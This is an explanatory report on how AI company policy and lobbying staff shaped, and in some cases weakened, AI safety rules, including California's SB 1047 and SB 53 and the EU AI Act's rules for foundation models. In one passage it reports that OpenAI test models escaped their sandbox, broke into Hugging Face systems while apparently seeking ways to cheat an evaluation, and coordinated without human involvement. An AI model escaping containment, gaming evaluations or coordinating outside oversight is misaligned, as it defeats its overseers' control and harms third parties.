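# The moral responsibility of AI company policy and lobbying staff for weakening safety regulation

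## What do AI companies' policy staff do, and why is it a moral question?

Policy staff at an AI company shape its positions on law and present them to officials. They include lobbyists, policy researchers, in-house lawyers and political strategists. Much of their work, such as tracking bills, briefing legislators and commenting on draft regulations, is routine in any large industry. But some of it has aimed to weaken rules that lawmakers proposed as safety measures. The main disputes concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. AI companies have also lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act and to have the US Congress override state AI laws.

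If a safety bill would have prevented a serious harm, employees who were paid to argue against it helped to take that protection away. This is true even though they don't train the models or vote on the bill, usually act within the law, and may sincerely think the bill is a bad one.

AI companies are spending more on lobbying. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), a watchdog group's review of federal disclosures, put the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) put Meta's spending for the same quarter at $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company. These totals reveal little about what the lobbyists wanted, because they combine lobbying on safety rules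 with lobbying on everything else a company wants from Washington, and because some companies favor more oversight. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 on subjects that included chip export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Judging any one employee therefore requires knowing what that person worked on.

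### Who decides, who drafts and who delivers

An executive with a title such as chief global affairs officer leads the policy staff. At OpenAI this is Chris Lehane, who worked in the Clinton White House, later helped Airbnb fight housing rules, and set up a political fund for the cryptocurrency industry. He took over OpenAI's global policy work in August 2024, according to Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, a profile based on interviews with 18 people. His counterpart at Anthropic is Sarah Heck, the head of public policy, who reports to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026).

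Outsiders can't easily see how much policy staff decide for themselves. Company leaders set the broad aims. In *Head of U.S. Federal Government Relations*, Anthropic advertised for someone to turn "strategic objectives" into campaigns with quarterly milestones and answer to senior leadership for the results. It wanted an operator and strategist, and did not require deep expertise in each subject. But a policy chief can also make consequential choices. After an advocacy group proposed a California ballot measure on child safety, OpenAI introduced a competing one, and its spokesperson told Lapowsky that Lehane had led that decision.

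Lower-ranking staff do the drafting. OpenAI's *Policy Manager, Global Affairs* (2026), a job advertisement, describes one such post, whose holder would analyze draft laws from around the world, collect the views of regional teams, consult colleagues in legal, research and product roles, and lay out the trade-offs for a decision. At Anthropic, the Public Policy team drafts the proposals that the company sends to lawmakers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In-house lawyers advise on what a bill would require and run the company's litigation. OpenAI told Lapowsky that its legal team, not Lehane, controls its demands for documents in lawsuits. The OpenAI post pays $171,000 to $280,000 and the Anthropic one pays $345,000 to $460,000. Both come with equity, so these employees stand to gain if the company's value rises.

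Delivery means presenting the position to officials, and companies choose the messenger to suit the audience. Anthropic has advertised for someone to build relationships with Democrats in the House of Representatives (*External Affairs, US Federal*). Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI hired a former Obama administration official to cover the Northeastern states and a Republican policy veteran to cover the Southeast. Sometimes the chief executive presents the position. When OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a licensing regime for large language models at a Senate hearing in May 2023, Anna Makanju, the company's policy head at the time, sat behind him. Altman has since retreated from the proposal. Communications staff present the same position to journalists and the public.

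Companies also hire outside consultants and lobbying firms. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, counted $4.94 million in federal lobbying spending by Anthropic since March 2023. Of that, $3.92 million went to the in-house team and $1.02 million to outside firms, one of which assigned six lobbyists to the account.

The US federal lobbying register is a poor guide to which policy staff helped to weaken a rule, because the law defines "lobbyist" more narrowly than ordinary usage, in which lobbying means paid, direct attempts to influence legislation or regulation. According to the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, a lobbyist under the Lobbying Disclosure Act is a person who, for pay, makes more than one "lobbying contact" with federal officials and spends at least 20% of their time for that client, over three months, on lobbying activities. Speeches, published articles and testimony to Congress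 are not contacts. Research is a lobbying activity if the researcher intends it, at the time, for use in contacts. A policy researcher could therefore spend every week preparing material for meetings with senators and not count as a lobbyist, as long as they never contacted officials themselves. The Act also excludes work on state or European laws.

### Allies who are not employees

Several other groups make the same case without working for the company. Investors, such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, own stakes in AI businesses and have their own political operations. Trade associations lobby for many firms at once, and US disclosure law treats the association, rather than its members, as the client. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Campaign Legal Center,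 which wants stricter limits on election money, estimated in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups with undisclosed donors ahead of the 2026 midterm elections.

These groups can overlap. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes state AI regulation, began in August 2025 with $100 million from backers who included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Lapowsky reports that Lehane helped create it, and cites a report in The Information that he still advises it informally. OpenAI refers questions about the super PAC to the super PAC itself. It would be unfair to blame an OpenAI analyst for the group's attack advertisements just because the company's president paid for some of them. But if these reports are right, Lehane has his own involvement to answer for. Anthropic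 listed support for federal candidates among the duties of the government relations post, so anyone who took that job also took on some electoral work.

### How a bill becomes law, and how to weaken it

In California a legislator introduces a bill, committees hear testimony and amend it, and both the Assembly and the Senate must pass it, in most cases by a simple majority. The governor then normally has 12 days to sign it, veto it or let it become law unsigned, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but the California Budget & Policy Center, a research group, describes overrides as extremely rare, so in practice the governor alone can end a bill that both chambers have passed.

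EU laws begin with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, each amend the proposal and must agree on the same text. They often settle their differences in trilogues, informal meetings that the Commission also attends. According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, more than 85% of laws under this procedure pass by the start of the second reading, so much of the bargaining happens early.

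Committee chairs in the US Congress largely decide which bills receive attention. The House can pass a bill by majority vote, but the Senate usually needs three-fifths of its members to end debate before it can vote on a bill. Both chambers must then approve identical text and send it to the president, whose veto stands unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) notes that bills often depart from this sequence.

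All three systems favor whoever wants to keep the law as it is, because a bill has to pass every stage and its opponents can stop it at any one of them. When a company wants a new law, such as one that would override state laws, the advantage goes to those who oppose it.

Defeat is only one of the outcomes a company might seek. Imagine a state bill that makes the developers of very large models test them for dangerous abilities, report accidents and pay fines if they fail to do so. A company's staff could:

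- defeat the bill, by persuading a committee to shelve it or a governor to veto it;
- narrow its scope, by raising the size threshold until few developers fall under it, or by striking out the duty to test;
- delay it, by moving the start date back a few years, which is a long time in this industry;
- remove the penalties, so that the duties remain on paper and breaking them costs little;
- move the decision to another level of government, most simply through preemption, a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same subject.

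Staff can also work across the states. Axios reported that Lehane uses the phrase "reverse federalism" for a strategy in which large states adopt similar rules, creating a national standard without Congress. Whether that weakens safety depends on how strict the shared rules are. The other tactics on this list do not always weaken safety either. Narrowing a bill can improve it if the original covered people who posed no danger, and a delay may give regulators time to hire the staff they need.

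### Is company policy research advice or lobbying?

Unlike companies in most industries, AI companies employ people to study how governments should regulate them, and publish some of that research. Anthropic's job advertisement for its federal lobbying chief described the company as "equal parts research lab, policy think-tank, and technology startup." People disagree about whether such work is public-minded advice or simply corporate lobbying, and the answer affects how much blame or credit a policy researcher deserves.

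The case for calling it advice starts with the fact that for years few people outside the companies and some universities understood the technology well enough to suggest rules for it. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Miles Brundage looks back on six years at OpenAI, some of them as head of policy research. His teams started the company's program for having outsiders probe its models for dangerous behavior, and they published on the regulation of frontier AI. In March 2026 Anthropic combined three of its research teams into an Anthropic Institute, with a different head from the Public Policy team, and promised candid reports on what only the builders of frontier systems can know.

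Skeptics answer that in any other industry people would call this lobbying and discount it. They argue that a company under pressure to earn a return on enormous investments will not, over time, pay a department to propose rules that cut into its profits. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, because executives can veto an awkward proposal or withhold resources from a team, and employees who want to keep their jobs and shares learn what not to write. The researchers' good standing among safety advocates then makes the company's position more credible than an ordinary lobbyist could. Skeptics tend to exempt technical safety research from this charge, because a company usually wants its products to be reliable and has much less reason to want outside constraints.

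Departing employees have given the skeptics some support. Brundage left in October 2024, writing that limits on publication had "become too much" and that people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with a financial interest in them. Lapowsky reports that Tom Cunningham, an OpenAI economist, left because he was concerned that the economic research team was becoming an advocacy arm of the company. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, insiders told WIRED that the company had grown warier of publishing on the economic harms of AI. OpenAI defended the team's analysis as rigorous and said that the company relies on technical input in forming its policy positions.

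These complaints are about what the company would let its researchers publish, not about fabrication. Brundage thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits on publication, had helped write OpenAI's, and believed that some people should stay inside to push for good policy. But with such limits, a paper from a company's policy team may make only sound claims and still mislead a legislator who does not know which papers were never published. The same work can be both honest research and lobbying, and US disclosure law already allows for this because it classes research by its intended use.

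### Complicity and the principal wrong

Suppose a clerk forges a safety certificate for a ferry. The owner knows the hull is rotten but takes on passengers, and they drown. Philosophers call the owner's act the principal wrong, meaning the wrongful act or outcome that an accomplice contributes to. The clerk is complicit in it, that is, morally responsible for contributing to, or taking part in, a wrong that someone else committed.

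A policy employee's case is less clear than the clerk's. The employee is more like someone who persuades the legislature that ferries need no certificates. That person forges nothing, the legislators can refuse, and in the United States the Constitution protects the right to petition them. The certificates may also be useless. But Nadler and Schulman point out in *Lobbying Ethics*, a guide from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, that a lobbyist often speaks for powerful interests while nobody speaks for the public.

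It also matters which wrong the employee is supposed to be complicit in. It could be a company's release of a model that it has good reason to think dangerous, or a crime that someone commits with the model's help. It could also have happened during the lawmaking, if company staff misled the officials who had to decide. If there was no wrong, because the bill would have done no good or the risk was never serious, the employee has nothing to be complicit in.

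If policy staff help to weaken a safety rule and harm results, what are they responsible for, given how many other people had to act before anyone was hurt? And is their part worse than that of the engineers who built the harmful system but had no influence on the law that might have prevented the harm?

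## What did company staff do about California's SB 1047 and the law that followed it?

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. AI companies stated their positions on both bills in dated letters signed by a named employee or executive, so it is unusually easy to find out who asked for what. But OpenAI had also been in contact with Wiener's staff for several months before it wrote to oppose SB 1047, and outsiders know little about those conversations.

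### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill applied to the developer of any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It also applied to anyone who spent over $10 million fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A state agency could have changed the operation thresholds from 2027, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. A small company could therefore have become a regulated developer only by spending more than $10 million on a single model.

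Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), most of a developer's duties concerned preventing "critical harm." The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity were included, but not harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

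Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so a company that had published a model for anyone to download would not have had to switch off other people's copies. The developer also had to write and follow a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. It had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol.

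The developer would then have to assess the model before releasing it, and could not release it if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year. A senior executive would sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. Incidents included events that hurt no one, such as a model doing something no user had asked for, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

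The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. A first violation carried a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later ones up to 30%. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages or ask a court to order a company to comply. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, and how it compared with similar developers' protocols.

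The bill also barred developers from stopping or punishing employees who told the attorney general or the labor commissioner that the company was breaking the rules, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. It counted contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks as employees.

### Anthropic's request for amendments

On July 23, 2024, Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee about SB 1047. The company did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to support it if the legislature made all of the changes proposed in the letter. If the legislature made only some of them, the company said it might or might not support the bill (Anthropic, 2024).

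Dempsey agreed with Wiener about the danger. He expected AI systems to become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and did not think private companies had enough incentive to prevent it. His main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement," the state's power to sue a company over its precautions before anything had gone wrong. He argued that AI safety was too new for a state agency to know which precautions work. Anthropic's safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product.

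Dempsey proposed that companies write their own protocols, without the state prescribing the contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, he thought the company should share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. His reason was that a developer can in principle train a model to refuse, whereas a laptop maker has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using its product.

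Anthropic wanted to take powers away from the state, but it also accepted a kind of liability that others in the industry rejected. In June, the startup investor Y Combinator sent a letter signed by over 100 startups, arguing that people who abuse language models, rather than the developers, should be responsible, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

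### Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and Google

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which held stakes in nearly 100 AI development firms, came close to rejecting the bill outright in an August 2 letter to Wiener. It expected the bill to bring California almost no benefit, because existing law already made it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. It predicted that startups would soon cross the bill's thresholds, since the computing power used for training was growing about fourfold a year. It also thought that the bill favored closed models over open-source ones, which outsiders can download and modify, and that it violated the US Constitution by burdening interstate commerce.

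Some of the firm's objections were to details that the legislature could fix. The version it had read required executives to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury, and the firm warned that this would frighten developers away. It also complained that competitors could obtain confidential safety documents through a public records request. The final text contains no perjury clause and exempts the protocols and audit reports from public records requests. Wiener had called some of the firm's public claims about the bill misleading, which the firm denied.

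Meta releases its Llama models for others to build on, and its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, made open source his main concern. In early August, he told the Los Angeles Times editorial board that Meta shared Wiener's goals but worried about the bill's effect on innovation, and that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix" (Los Angeles Times, *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024). Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, also spoke out against the bill, as did the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team. Fortune (2024) reported that opponents objected to the bill's focus on models themselves rather than on how people use them.

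Google also raised concerns with Wiener. Google DeepMind, like OpenAI and Anthropic, already had a voluntary safety framework of the general kind the bill would have made compulsory.

### What the legislature changed

On August 15 the bill passed the appropriations committee with amendments that Wiener said took Anthropic's concerns into account. The amendments removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have received companies' safety plans. They also changed the legal standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe to "reasonable care." Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the changes seemed to be more about optics than substance, and did little for universities or open-source developers.

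Comparing Dempsey's list with the final text shows how much Anthropic got:

| Anthropic's request in July | The final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to an existing agency and created a Board of Frontier Models to approve that agency's regulations |
| Sharply limit the state's power to act before any harm | Allowed penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, but let the attorney general seek court orders to enforce the whole bill |
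| Make the quality of a company's protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Included this |
| Take out perjury and criminal penalties | Took them out |
| Drop rules on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models | Dropped them |
| Drop the duty of large computing providers to check their customers | Kept it |
| Limit whistleblower protection to direct employees, and to false statements or breaches of the protocol | Kept the wider protection, with contractors included |
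| Allow 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours | Kept 72 hours |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept one, for harms of comparable severity |
| Stop courts from ordering a company to delete a model | No longer mentioned deletion among the remedies |

Anthropic wrote again on August 21, in a letter to Newsom signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic (2024) described the new version of the bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs." Amodei praised the requirement that companies publish a protocol and be honest about it, because nothing then prevented them from making misleading statements about their safety tests. He still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, the state's control over auditors, the 72-hour deadline and the breadth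 of the whistleblower protections. He also blamed the bill's supporters for part of the opposition, because they had been slow to remove unnecessary burdens.

Amodei offered the letter to help Newsom decide, and did not ask him to sign the bill. The letter is best read as qualified approval, but Silicon Republic listed Anthropic among the bill's opponents the next day.

### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's reply

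OpenAI's letter opposing the bill is also dated August 21. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, signed it and addressed it to Wiener, with a copy to Newsom. Chris Lehane took over OpenAI's global policy work that month, but the letter doesn't show whether he or his staff had a part in it.

Kwon mainly argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. He wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with them. He argued that every agency would be weaker if states competed for the few people who understood these risks. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, and cited members of Congress who shared that fear.

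In its defense, OpenAI (2024) cited its voluntary safety commitments to the White House and its endorsement of a bill in Congress to give legal backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that worked on testing advanced models. Kwon supported the aim of developing frontier models safely and saw a role for states on narrower subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

Wiener answered the same day in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), writing that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill." He agreed that Congress would ideally deal with the matter but doubted that it would, and noted that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. He argued that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving the state, because it applied to anyone doing business there. On national security, he pointed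 out that two former defense officials had endorsed the bill. He added that OpenAI had repeatedly promised to do the kind of safety evaluations the bill required.

Wiener's point about the provisions is mostly right. Kwon named some of them, including the safety protocols, the attorney general's enforcement powers and the Board of Frontier Models, but his complaint was that a state would be in charge of them. He did not argue that the tests were impossible, that the shutdown duty was unreasonable or that the thresholds were in the wrong place, and he proposed no amendments. Anthropic's two letters, by contrast, go through the bill clause by clause. Unlike Kwon, Amodei was concerned that Congress would not act in time, though he accepted that national security risks might in theory be best handled at the federal level.

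### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 on August 28, and the Senate passed it by 29 to 9 the next day, according to Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress had already asked Newsom for a veto. So had the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), which called the requirements premature and said they duplicated federal efforts. Some AI company employees signed a letter supporting the bill.

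Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In his message to the Senate, he gave three main reasons (Newsom, 2024). First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. Second, it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. Third, it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

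Newsom's reasons overlapped only partly with the companies' objections. His second reason resembles the objection that the bill should have focused on how people use AI. But his first was that the bill might miss dangerous models, whereas Andreessen Horowitz had complained that it would cover too many developers. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

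### SB 53 and OpenAI's letter of 2025

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic. The group reported in June 2025, and in July Wiener rewrote his pending bill, SB 53, to follow its advice. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the idea behind the law. Companies know most about the risks, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. Lawmakers can later use that evidence to decide on stricter rules.

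This was close to what Dempsey had proposed for the period before any harm occurs. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as narrower than its predecessor and "light-touch." The bill required large developers to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model, but it set no standards for what the protocol should achieve. A developer would have to disclose whether it could shut a model down, but the bill did not require it to have that ability. Developers had 15 days to report most incidents, the limit Anthropic had wanted in 2024. Trade groups led the opposition. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed it unless the legislature amended it.

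On August 11, 2025, OpenAI's Lehane wrote to Newsom with a proposal that did not mention SB 53 by name. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it either signed a parallel set of rules, such as the EU's Code of Practice (a voluntary code for developers under the AI Act), or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. Compliance would have depended on whether a company had signed up rather than on how well it had performed. OpenAI would have satisfied California's rules more or less from the start, because it had announced a week before the letter that it would sign the EU code and had already committed to letting a federal center test its models.

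Lehane argued that the idea would avoid duplication. He said national bodies could run tests that states could not, because some tests require secret information and national security expertise. He also said Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would gain if those laws burdened their American competitors. He asked for exemptions for smaller developers, who were less able to afford compliance. A year earlier, his colleague Kwon had wanted the federal government to regulate instead of the states. Lehane was prepared to accept state rules if compliance elsewhere counted.

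Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law. It repeated that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but wrote that AI development would not pause until Washington reached a consensus. It preferred SB 53's disclosure requirements to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Amodei had described the final version of SB 1047 less harshly a year earlier.

The legislature passed SB 53 and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law was weaker than the version the Assembly committee had described in July, which would have covered developers with annual revenue over $100 million and required outside audits from 2030. The final law set the revenue threshold at $500 million and did not require the audits. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the law was weakened after lobbying by the tech industry. In a later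 article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell reported that late amendments had also reduced the number of people who could claim whistleblower protection. Neither finding establishes which company's staff asked for which change.

Whether OpenAI opposed SB 53 depends on what counts as opposition. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, wrote that the company had lobbied against the bill. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI did not support the bill until after Newsom signed it, but has since backed laws in New York and Illinois with stronger requirements. In his letter, Lehane did not ask for a veto, but he did ask for an exemption that would have left the law with little effect on OpenAI.

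### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the models had reportedly been looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI staff later said that the models had coordinated through message boards, without human involvement. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins.

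SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in, but the company did so anyway. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. That bill defined incidents more loosely and included unrequested behavior by a model even if it harmed nobody, but only if the behavior made a critical harm demonstrably more likely. It is not certain that the break-in would have qualified.

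On August 21, 2026, exactly two years after Kwon's letter, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California on LinkedIn to strengthen SB 53. The team wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quoted the team's definition of these incidents as conduct that could get past another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The team also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

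OpenAI was now asking for duties that begin before a model's release, as many of SB 1047's would have. Its request was still much narrower than that bill, leaving out the outside audits, the mandatory shutdown capability and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

The company said it aimed to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry" and described the request as part of its "reverse federalism" strategy of aligning state laws. Lehane said separately that he wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development. He expected an opportunity for one early in 2027, when a new Congress would meet.

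Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells systems for controlling AI, suspected a commercial motive. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that would struggle to afford them, though he added that the rules might still be necessary. Nathan Calvin works for Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53 and that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. He found OpenAI's claim to have supported the law "a little funny," given how it had behaved at the time, but he welcomed the request itself. He wrote that the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers, and that hearing it from OpenAI helped.

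The request reached Sacramento in the last days of the legislative session, and The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that it might be too late for the changes to pass that year. In November 2026, Ziosi still listed serious incident reporting among the things California needed to improve.

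## What did they do about the EU AI Act's rules for foundation models?

California's SB 1047 was about the most powerful models from the start, but the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, sorted AI systems by what people use them for and set no rules for the models underneath. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity then surprised EU legislators. The legislators spent much of 2023 arguing over foundation models, which developers train on broad data and which other companies can adapt to many tasks. The Act's final text calls them "general-purpose AI models."

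### Why the "high risk" label mattered

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires little more than disclosure from systems such as chatbots, and sets no requirements for most others. Whether a system is high risk depends on its context of use, and *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) gives immigration, critical infrastructure and education as examples. A company that sells software for screening job applicants must document how the software works, provide for human oversight and pass a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the Act's requirements.

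One customer may use a model like OpenAI's GPT-3 to write advertisements while another uses it to rank job applicants. If the law treated GPT-3 itself as high risk, OpenAI would have to meet the full set of duties whatever its customers did with it. Google and Microsoft lobbied instead for the duties to fall on the customer who chose the risky use, often a smaller company that knew little about how OpenAI had trained the model.

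### OpenAI's white paper

Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, which TIME obtained through a freedom of information request, the employees were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high risk (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). A Commission source told Perrigo that they did not explain what good regulation would look like. The company explained this in a seven-page white paper that it sent to Commission and Council officials in September.

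OpenAI made four main requests. Parliament approved its version of the Act the following June, and Perrigo compared the two:

| OpenAI's request in September 2022 | Parliament's text of June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose systems from the high-risk rules if the provider rules out high-risk uses, regularly assesses possible misuse and takes reasonable steps against it | Did not treat these systems as high risk in themselves, but gave foundation models a shorter list of duties |
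| Drop an amendment that would make a system high risk if its text could pass for a human's or its video for authentic | Left the amendment out |
| Allow safety updates without a new conformity assessment | Perrigo reports no matching change |
| In education and hiring, cover only uses that materially affect a person's opportunities | Added an exemption for systems that have no material effect on decisions or merely assist with them |

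OpenAI made the first request in response to a draft from the French government, which chaired the Council's negotiations at the time. Under that draft, providers could avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused." OpenAI fairly objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse, and its proposed replacement would have made them look for it. But in the same paper, OpenAI described its safeguards as "industry-leading" and suggested that they should be enough to keep its systems out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now read this as a request to let the company regulate itself.

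The other requests were narrower. OpenAI agreed that a system that makes hiring decisions, or serves as a main input to them, should count as high risk, but it wanted to exclude tools such as one customer's product for drafting job descriptions, which a person reviews before publication. It accepted that a provider should withdraw a safety update and seek a new assessment if the update later proved harmful. It also supported a quick procedure for adding high-risk uses to the list and letting the Commission remove old ones.

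Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who reviewed the paper for TIME, said of the dropped amendment that OpenAI "got what they asked for." OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its comments. Its spokesperson also said it had supported making foundation models a separate category, so it did not oppose every duty on its models. Parliament's text would have required developers of foundation models to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose the use of copyrighted training data. OpenAI had sent the paper to the Commission and the Council rather than to Parliament, and the overlap alone does not prove that the paper persuaded anyone.

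### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cédric O

Parliament still had to agree on a text with the member governments, and the most effective opposition during those negotiations came from two European start-ups. Arthur Mensch and two colleagues founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. Cédric O, who had been France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022, was also a cofounder and held shares through his consulting company. He advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a French parliamentary inquiry.

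Mistral opened a Brussels office in the summer of 2023 and put O in charge of EU relations, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, an opinion piece by a campaigner against corporate lobbying. O also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness.

Mistral argued that the law should regulate how people use models rather than the models themselves. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced, Mensch compared a foundation model to the programming language C. He wrote that governments ban malicious software but do not regulate C, even though someone might write malware in it. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, made the same case in lobbying papers that the watchdog LobbyControl obtained. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence, counted 12 meetings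 from June to November 2023 between the company and German ministers or state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In August the company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, was a guest at the German cabinet's retreat.

In November, France and Germany told the other negotiators that they wanted the proposed rules for foundation models withdrawn. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting early. The two governments argued that the rules would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that on November 18 they and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing a code of conduct instead of binding rules. Under this proposal, the Act would have covered the ChatGPT application but not GPT-4, the model behind it, according to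 Meyer's *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023). Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament's team, rejected this, writing that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to include transparency and cybersecurity, which was what Parliament was asking for.

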